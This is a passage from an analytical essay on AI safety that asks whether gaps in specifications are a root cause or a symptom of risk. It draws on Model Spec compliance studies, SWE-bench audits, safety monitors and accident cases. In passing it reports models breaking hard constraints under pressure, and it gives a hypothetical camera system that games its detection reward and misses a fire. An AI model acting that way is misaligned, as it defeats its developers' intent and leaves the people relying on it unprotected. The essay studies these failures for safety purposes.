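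The researchers therefore tested five OpenAI models against the April 2025 Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied, and the majority decided. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
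| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and all of them fail, there may have been no answer that would pass. Zhang and colleagues examined such cases and found contradictions between rules. For example, the Model Spec called for both assuming the best intentions and avoiding harm. If a user asks for information that has both a research use and a dangerous one, refusing violates the first rule and answering may violate the second. The table alone isn't enough to show that contradictory rules caused the failures, since a hard request could cause both disagreement and mistakes even under a perfect document.

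In other cases, the Model Spec left a specification gap, even though a company had written it specifically to describe model behaviour. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence from household items, all five models refused. Some then suggested safer ways to protect oneself, and others offered nothing more. A user would see a large difference between these answers, but they all complied with the Model Spec, and it did not determine which was preferable.

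The judges often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when a majority of judges had to object, but 49.4% of the time when one objection was enough. Estimates of how often the document fails therefore depend heavily on who interprets it.

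Three of the five researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they tested a competitor's document because, they explain, it was the only detailed one publicly available at the time. OpenAI has since published its own evaluations of how well models follow the Model Spec, along with the test data and a log of changes to the document. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), a later study in the same line of research, cites all of these.

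Models can also break rules that are clear. *BMMS* (2026) measured how often models under pressure broke the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o broke 41.5% of them, but it was sixteen months older than the document. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after the document, broke 31.7%. Two Claude models, which Anthropic had not trained on OpenAI's rules, broke 22.0% and 23.2%. These figures are a poor guide to everyday behaviour because the models were tested under pressure, but they suggest that general training can matter more for compliance than whether the developer wrote the rule. Every model, including OpenAI's, did better on Anthropic's constitution, so its constraints were probably easier to follow in this test.

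Adding rules covers more cases but creates more opportunities for conflict. A document with 300 rules has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs that could conflict, and adding one rule creates 300 more. Most pairs will never apply to the same request. Finding the ones that do requires either a search like that of Zhang and colleagues or reports from users. A company can settle some conflicts by ranking its rules, as OpenAI does with its order of authority, but two rules of equal rank can still conflict.

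### Why somebody has to keep watching

Each of these remedies depends on something that can change after release. A supplier may alter a workpiece, a storm may reach a street before the warning does, and pedestrians may start to step out closer to the car. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, accounts for such changes in the structure of the safety case. Showing that a model meets its written safety requirements in the defined environment supports only one of four claims. Engineers must also show that they have integrated the model safely into the larger system, that they monitor it in operation, and that they control updates.

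Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divide a safety monitor into three guards that check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the braking system, the first might check for snow, the second for a dirty lens, and the third for a pedestrian who disappears from one image to the next. Each guard needs a recovery action, such as slowing down or handing control to a driver. The templates also call for engineers to list reasons a claim might be false, such as an overlooked hazard, and to answer each one.

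A monitor can use the model's uncertainty as a warning sign. Steimers and Schneider describe a robot that, when its uncertainty is high, moves its arm to a safe position and then asks a person to check. But they caution that a common measure of uncertainty, the distance of an input from the boundary between two classes, means little where training data are scarce. A detector could therefore be wrong about the person lying on a dark road while showing low uncertainty. This is a reason to check the environment and the other sensors separately, without relying on the model's uncertainty.

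Slow changes need a different kind of monitoring. Steimers and Schneider want systems to detect drift and distinguish it from ordinary noise, but their example of concept drift would be hard for any system to detect. A model determines how close a worker can safely stand to a machine, and the factory then speeds the machine up. The distance sensor returns the same readings, but the model's answers are now dangerous. Whoever changes the speed has to know that the accuracy of the model's answers depends on it.

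Counts of failures in use can leave out those that have no consequences. If the detector misses a pedestrian who has already stepped back onto the kerb, nothing happens and the log records an empty road. Engineers need another sensor or a person to discover the miss. Hu and colleagues' consistency requirement might help, because it works without correct labels. A company could add artificial frost to recorded pictures from a new city and count how often the detector changed its answer. A rise would show that something was wrong, though a detector that was consistently wrong would still go unnoticed.

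Updates can reopen a gap that monitoring has helped to close. If a developer adds pictures of floods and retrains the model, the new model may also behave differently on dry roads, so the old test results no longer apply. The problem is worse for systems that keep learning during operation because, as Steimers and Schneider note, they can move away from their original specification over time and are difficult to validate.

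Steimers and Schneider recommend a practice from medical devices, where manufacturers must monitor the market after a sale. The manufacturer collects press reports, research and accident data about its product and similar ones, and withdraws or corrects the product if a new risk appears. Picardi and colleagues show how such information can lead to a new requirement. In their example, engineers learn that pedestrians pushing bicycles have caused failures, so they require the training set to include enough pictures of such people and then check that it does.

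That last step requires someone with the duty and authority to take it. Uber had not built what its operators knew about jaywalkers into its software before the crash in Tempe.

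## Whether the gap is a root cause or a symptom

A company that wants to reduce risk can look for missing requirements or make the system's job simpler. Which is better depends partly on where the risk comes from. Steimers and Schneider credit Ashmore and colleagues with naming incomplete specification as a source of risk, but argue that it results from complex tasks and operating environments, and that this complexity is "the actual original source of risk".

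### From complexity to a missing requirement

Their argument has five steps:

1. It makes sense to use AI for tasks that conventional technology cannot do.
2. These tasks are usually very complex. The complexity can lie in the task, as in classifying people, or in the surroundings, as in driving, and often it lies in both.
3. The number of possible situations is very large and keeps growing as the surroundings change, so people can hardly analyse and describe them all.
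4. Developers base the specification on this analysis, so it inevitably turns out rather vague and incomplete.
5. Complexity is therefore the original source of risk, and the incomplete specification is its consequence.

Steimers and Schneider use the same reasoning to explain why AI systems can seem erratic. A model is deterministic unless it keeps learning during use, so it always gives the same answer for the same picture. People find its behaviour unpredictable because nobody has fully analysed the situations it might encounter.

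The third step is weaker than it looks, because a single rule, such as the one about stopping within the visible distance, can cover billions of situations. The last step also doesn't follow from the others. Even if complexity produces the gap, other things might too, and the gap might still deserve attention of its own.

Just before Steimers and Schneider name complexity as the original source, they mention another cause. They write that creating the specification is especially difficult for machine-learned systems because developers derive the model indirectly from data. That difficulty comes from how the system is built, and the complexity of the task is at most the reason for building it that way.

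### A list of eight sources

The claim about complexity is part of a larger project. Steimers and Schneider work at a German institute for occupational safety, and they wanted a list of AI-specific sources of risk that people could use when assessing a machine or an assistance system. They arrived at eight. Fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control are mainly ethical matters. The other five affect reliability and robustness:

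- complexity of the task and the environment
- transparency and explainability
- security
- hardware
- technological maturity, meaning how much experience people have with the technology

Incomplete specification has no entry of its own and comes under complexity.

They drew up the list from research literature and then compared it with published measures for assuring the quality of AI systems, with the European Commission's draft AI law and expert guidelines, and with work at the international standards bodies. Finally, they tested it against fatal accidents. A risk assessment based on the list should have addressed the technical faults that investigators later found. Weak hardware had contributed to some accidents but was not on the list, so they added it.

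The accident test was a sensible way to look for missing entries, and it found one, but it cannot show which entry causes which. Suppose a factory camera fails to recognise a worker in a raincoat. Either "complexity" or "incomplete specification" as a heading should have led an assessor to consider unusual clothing. A list with either heading would pass the test, so the accidents give no reason to prefer one to the other.

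Steimers and Schneider acknowledge that new accidents or methods may reveal further sources of risk, and that people can dispute where an entry in their taxonomy belongs. For example, measures that make a system fairer can also make it more robust. The AI risk repository includes their taxonomy, but it collects classifications without testing the causal claims behind them.

### What changing each thing would do

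A driver brakes hard every day, which wears down the brake pads and triggers a warning light. Hard braking is the root cause, the worn pads are an intermediate cause, and the light is a symptom. Gentler driving would make the car safer in the long run, and new pads would make it safer even if the driver kept braking hard. Removing the bulb would turn the light off but leave the car as dangerous as before.

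In general, changing a root cause changes the risk, and nothing else in the analysis produces the root cause. An intermediate cause results from an earlier cause, but changing the intermediate cause still changes the risk even if the earlier cause stays the same. A symptom also results from an earlier cause, but changing the symptom alone does not affect the risk.

Invented figures can show how these definitions apply to the specification gap. Let u be the share of a car's hours in situations that neither the requirements nor the training data cover. Let h be the rate of harmful events per hour in those situations and k the rate in all others. Then

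risk = u × h + (1 − u) × k

Suppose u is 2%, h is 10⁻³ and k is 10⁻⁵. The company could keep the car out of difficult districts, add requirements and train the car to meet them, or improve how it performs in situations already covered.

| Change | u | k | Risk per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10⁻⁵ | 2.98 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Narrower environment | 0.2% | 10⁻⁵ | 1.20 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Added requirements | 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 1.99 × 10⁻⁵ |
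| Half as many errors in covered situations | 2% | 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.49 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adding requirements lowers the risk by a third although the streets are as complex as before. In this example, the gap is therefore an intermediate cause. The formula also shows when it would be only a symptom. Written another way,

risk = k + u × (h − k)

so if the car did equally well in covered and uncovered situations, h would equal k and the size of the gap would make no difference.

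Even with no gap, a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour would remain. Complexity may contribute to this remaining risk too, because a crowded junction is harder to drive through than an empty road even when the requirements cover both. Complexity can therefore add to the risk both directly and through the gap.

These figures illustrate the terms and are not evidence about real systems. Narrowing the environment does best in the table because the example assumes that it removes nine tenths of the uncovered hours and that the added requirements remove half.

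### Go, proofs and aircraft

A task can be complex without having a gap in its specification. The board game Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to list, yet its rules fit on a page and determine the winner of every finished game. Even if a learned Go or chess program plays badly, its makers can always find out whether it won.

Suppose the makers instead want a program that gives beginners an enjoyable game. The board and the number of positions stay the same, but there is now a gap because nobody can fully define an enjoyable game. Some beginners want to win half the time, while others would feel insulted if they learned that the program had let them win.

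Finding a mathematical proof can take decades, but a program can check every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. An AI system that searches for proofs therefore has a complete test of success once somebody has translated the theorem into the checker's language. If the translator forgets a condition, the system may correctly prove a different statement from the one intended. The gap is then in the translation, and such a gap can occur even when the theorem is simple.

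Aircraft collision avoidance is closer to the braking system, because it also involves machines moving through the physical world. For ACAS Xu, a system intended for drones, designers calculated a large table that scores possible advice, such as turning left or holding course, for many combinations of the distance, direction and speed of two aircraft. The table needed a lot of memory, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce it. They can check a network against every entry in the table, which nobody can do for a pedestrian detector. The training data came from a rule that people had already written down, so learning from it leaves little of the networks' intended behaviour unspecified.

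Airspace is complex, but the designers dealt with much of that complexity before any training began. They had to model how aircraft move and decide how much worse a collision is than an unnecessary turn. If their model omits something, such as a third aircraft nearby, the table omits it too, and so does a network that reproduces the table perfectly.

Steimers and Schneider could reply that Go is not complex in their sense, because people can describe it completely. They use "complexity" in two ways. Sometimes it means a very large number of possible situations, and Go shows that this alone need not make a specification incomplete. At other times it means that something is very hard to describe completely. In that sense the claim is safe but not very informative, since people can be expected to describe such things incompletely.

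The claim would be more useful if it combined how many situations call for different treatment with how hard it is to say what the right treatment is. Go scores low on both measures, while city driving scores high on both. People could in principle estimate these scores before writing a specification, then test whether products with higher scores tend to have larger gaps.

### Broken tests in a closed setting

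Programming tests avoid the complications of weather, traffic and passers-by. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, an AI model receives a description of a fault in an open-source program and must change the code to fix it. The faults are real ones that programmers have already fixed. The model passes only if its code passes every hidden test, and these tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

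Many of the original SWE-bench problems were badly specified, so in 2024 software engineers reviewed 1,699 of them, with three experts on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. OpenAI chose these problems because a model struggled with them, so the percentage is not an estimate for the other 362.

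Complexity contributes more to one of the two main kinds of fault than to the other. In 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked for something that the description never mentioned. In one of these problems, programmers had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested repair and still failed. Complexity explains very little of this gap, because the setting was closed and two more sentences would have completed the description.

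In another 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the description, so a program that did the same job under another name failed. Adding the name to the description would have ruled out good solutions for no reason. The better remedy is a test that accepts every correct program and rejects every wrong one, which is hard to write. OpenAI describes such problems as "inherently complex", and finding them took several rounds of expert review. This part of the audit supports Steimers and Schneider if complexity includes the difficulty of stating what counts as correct.

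GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter, so it had probably seen the release notes in training and learned from them what the description left out. The gap therefore depends on the model as well as on the task.

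OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company later withdrew that recommendation after finding that about 30% of its tasks were flawed too. The Decoder attributes the flaws to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which is a plausible cause and a different one from complexity. Programmers write tests to check their own fixes and have no reason to make them fair to a stranger who has read only a short description, so tests that were adequate for their original use became faulty when somebody reused them.

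Steimers and Schneider give another hypothetical example in their discussion of complexity. A camera system whose reward increases when it detects people might learn to follow one person with its sensors and miss a critical event elsewhere. This could happen even in a bare room with one person and one fire, because the designers rewarded detection and forgot to reward watching the rest of the room.

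### Gaps in ordinary software

People wrote incomplete specifications long before machine learning was common. In 1982, Swartout and Balzer argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* that nobody can finish a specification before the programming starts.

One of their examples is a stack, among the simplest structures in computing. It is a list in which a program always adds and removes items at the same end. A programmer can store it in a form that grows as needed or in an array, which has a fixed size. In an array, the stack can fill up, so the specification now needs a rule for what to do then. The rule was missing because an unlimited stack doesn't need one, not because someone was careless.

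Their other example is the search command in a text editor. If programmers build it from an existing routine that allows wild cards, symbols that can stand for any text, they may add wild cards to the specification. They then have to decide how a user can search for the wild-card symbol itself, a question that did not exist before. Swartout and Balzer found both effects when they specified a controller for a machine that routes packages.

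The stack example supports Steimers and Schneider in one respect, because it shows that a specification can have a gap even when the system does not learn from data. The 1993 Warsaw landing is a higher-stakes example, since the aircraft's braking logic was ordinary software. But a stack is simple, and its specification became incomplete because of a decision about how to build it.

Rueß and Burton distinguish safety problems that come from the difficulty of the task, whatever technique engineers use, from problems that come from a particular AI technique. They attribute the gap between what people intend and what they specify to the difficulty of the task. Performance limits, and how well people can explain or predict a model's results, depend on the technique. A simple statistical model and a deep neural network can differ greatly in these respects on the same task.

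The 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed show why this distinction is useful. The complexity of the task may explain why the data were consistent with many different classifiers, but it cannot explain why one did better than another on pixelated pictures, because they all had the same task. A different learning method might have reduced the variation between seeds on the same task.

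Rueß and Burton add that the two kinds of problem are closely related. Engineers often use machine learning because sensors give them a noisy and incomplete view of a complicated world, and the learned model then adds its own uncertainty. Steimers and Schneider could therefore trace even this added uncertainty back to complexity.

Engineers still have a choice of technique. Rueß and Burton describe a design in which a conventional controller runs beside the learned one. A monitor checks each action the learned controller proposes and switches to the conventional controller if the action would be unsafe. Engineers can also avoid using AI for a function if conventional methods are good enough. Both options can lower the risk without changing the street, so the choice of technique is also an intermediate cause, even when complexity was the reason for it.

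### Requirements that change the task

In the five-step argument, complexity affects the specification, but the specification can also reduce complexity. Rewriting the robot arm's requirement simplifies the software's task, and writing an operational design domain simplifies a car's environment.

This is not a contradiction, because the effects happen in sequence. The difficulty of recognising humans first leads to an incomplete requirement. Engineers then rewrite the requirement, which gives the software an easier task. But this makes it doubtful that complexity is the "original source", since a task's complexity depends partly on how the people writing the specification choose to state it.

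Steimers and Schneider can fairly reply that the rewording works because it reduces complexity. If complexity had nothing to do with the risk, an easier task would not help. The example supports their view that complexity is a good thing to change, though it also shows that writing a better specification is one way to change it.

### Where an investigator stops

Every cause has earlier causes. A car may brake too late because nobody wrote a requirement, and nobody wrote it because the streets are complex. But the car has to handle those streets only because a company decided to offer rides there, perhaps because a competitor already did. If the gap is merely a consequence of complexity, then the complexity is merely a consequence of that decision. Steimers and Schneider themselves say that people should ask how far a task should be automated as well as how far it can be.

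*Root Cause Analysis* (Ladkin, 2012) describes root cause analysis as the process by which engineers try to explain an event causally. One use is in quality control. If only 80% of the items from a production line pass inspection, the engineers want to know what to change so that 99.9% pass. They can reasonably stop once they find a change they can make that has the desired effect, without tracing the causes further back.

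Stopping at the first apparent root cause of an accident can be misleading. In *Engineering a Safer World*, MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson discusses the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant and killed thousands of people. A worker had washed out some pipes without inserting a disk to seal them off, which could easily be called the root cause. The person responsible for inserting the disk had not come to work, and management had stopped sending replacements for absent staff. The plant was losing money, and the company had cut its maintenance and operating staff in half. Several safety devices, including the refrigeration unit and the flare tower, were also out of operation. A similar leak had happened a year earlier, and nobody had found and corrected its underlying causes.

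Leveson concludes that some other small error would have set off the accident if the worker had inserted the disk. She quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who thought that if one "root cause" of such an accident were blocked, another would very likely set it off later. She thinks the concept of a root cause needs to be reconsidered.

Most of this criticism concerns single events, such as a missing disk, and complexity is not an event. In some ways, Steimers and Schneider do what Leveson recommends, because they look past the immediate fault to the conditions that made it likely. But they stop at the task and its surroundings, while Leveson would also examine budgets, staffing and management. The difference is important for the Tempe crash, because complexity does not explain why Uber's software made no provision for jaywalkers, even though its operators met them regularly. An explanation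 would have to include how Uber passed information from its operators to its programmers.

Accident investigators seem to stop looking for causes when it is practical to stop. *Stop Rules*, a blog post by the diving-safety consultancy The Human Diver, cites a 2010 study of 22 investigators from fields such as rail, shipping and nuclear power, and concludes that they stop once a fix is available. This is a second-hand account of a small study, but if it is right, a software team will tend to find a missing requirement, and an institute that advises on workplace design will tend to find an overly complex task. Both may be right about a cause they can change.

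Whether adding a requirement would reduce harm is a factual matter, regardless of whether people call the missing requirement a root cause or a symptom, so the choice of where to stop tracing causes need not be arbitrary. Leveson has called for a less subjective understanding of accidents and developed a model based on systems theory for that purpose.

### A defence of Steimers and Schneider

The strongest defense of Steimers and Schneider's list is that it is meant for assessing risk early in a project, before anyone has finished the specification. At that stage, people can see that a robot will work among visitors in a hospital lobby, but they cannot see which requirement the specification will omit. They can already fill in an entry for "complexity." Steimers and Schneider also never claim that missing requirements are harmless. They urge developers to understand the environment as completely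 as possible during the specification phase, which would be pointless if the gap were only a symptom.

They could also concede that each omission has its own history and still maintain that complexity determines how many there are. Suppose a product needs n requirements and its developers overlook each with probability q. The expected number of omissions is

omissions = n × q

If developers overlook 2% of requirements, a simple product that needs 50 has 1 omission on average, and a complex one that needs 5,000 has 100. Better reviews might halve that rate, but the complex product would still have 50 omissions. To get down to 1, its developers would have to overlook only one requirement in 5,000. In practice, the rate is probably higher for the complex product, because some of its requirements are harder to think of or to write down.

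This defence works well for cars in cities, where the number of situations is large and careful people still miss some, as the flooded streets of 2026 showed. It works less well as a general statement about where risk comes from. In the formula, halving q has the same effect as halving n, so complexity and oversight are both causes. The simple product also has one omission on average, and that omission may be dangerous.

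These cases suggest that the gap is an intermediate cause. Complexity produces much of it in open environments, but so do causes such as the choice of technique, the reuse of old material and the failure to get information to the people who need it. Steimers and Schneider are right that the gap is often a consequence, but they overstate the role of complexity when they call it the original source, because a simple task can have a gap and a game as complex as Go can have none. These few cases were picked to test the claim, so they can refute a universal statement but cannot show how often each cause is the main one.

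### What developers, assessors and regulators would do differently

Developers who regard complexity as the source will try to simplify the task before they write more requirements. Steimers and Schneider want them to check whether a safety function needs machine learning at all. Those who think the gap itself is a cause will look for omissions even in products that seem simple, for example by asking operators what surprises them. Those who blame the technique can train several models and compare them, or add a conventional controller.

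They cannot tell from the label "root cause" which of these to do first. In the invented figures, the narrower environment lowers the risk by 1.78 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the added requirements lower it by 0.99 × 10⁻⁵. If the narrower environment costs €1 million a year in lost fares and the requirements cost €200,000, the requirements reduce the risk nearly three times as much per euro. A company with enough money might do both, although the reductions in risk would overlap, because some of the new requirements would concern districts where its cars no longer drive.

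A complexity rating is useful at the start of a project because it helps an assessor decide where to look hardest. But an assessor who relies on it alone could approve a delivery robot whose designers rewarded speed and forgot about clearance, because a corridor is a fairly simple place. Conversely, an assessor who only looks for gaps in the specification may find every page in order and miss what it never mentions.

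Rueß and Burton describe three conditions that would help with both, proposed as an alternative to standards that prescribe how engineers must work. The system must do what it is supposed to do under foreseeable circumstances, people must have properly captured what it is supposed to do, and it must not cause unacceptable harm. The robot could meet the first condition but fail the second. As of 2022, they knew of no large-scale use of these conditions for certification.

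Regulators who accept complexity as the source of the gap would impose stricter duties as the environment becomes more open, and might limit where a product may operate. That is reasonable, but companies could also use the inevitability of an incomplete specification as an excuse. After an accident, a company could say that no one can foresee everything, which is true but doesn't show that this omission was unforeseeable. However, a law that demanded a complete specification would be impossible to obey on an open street, and companies might comply on paper by describing a much narrower use than they expect.

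A regulator could instead require a company to record, for each serious incident, which requirement was missing, whether anyone in the company already knew of the situation, and what covering that situation would have cost. If nobody had encountered the situation before, that would suggest the environment was the root cause, and the regulator might restrict where the product operates. If operators had been reporting it for months, the regulator would have reason to examine how the company handles such reports.
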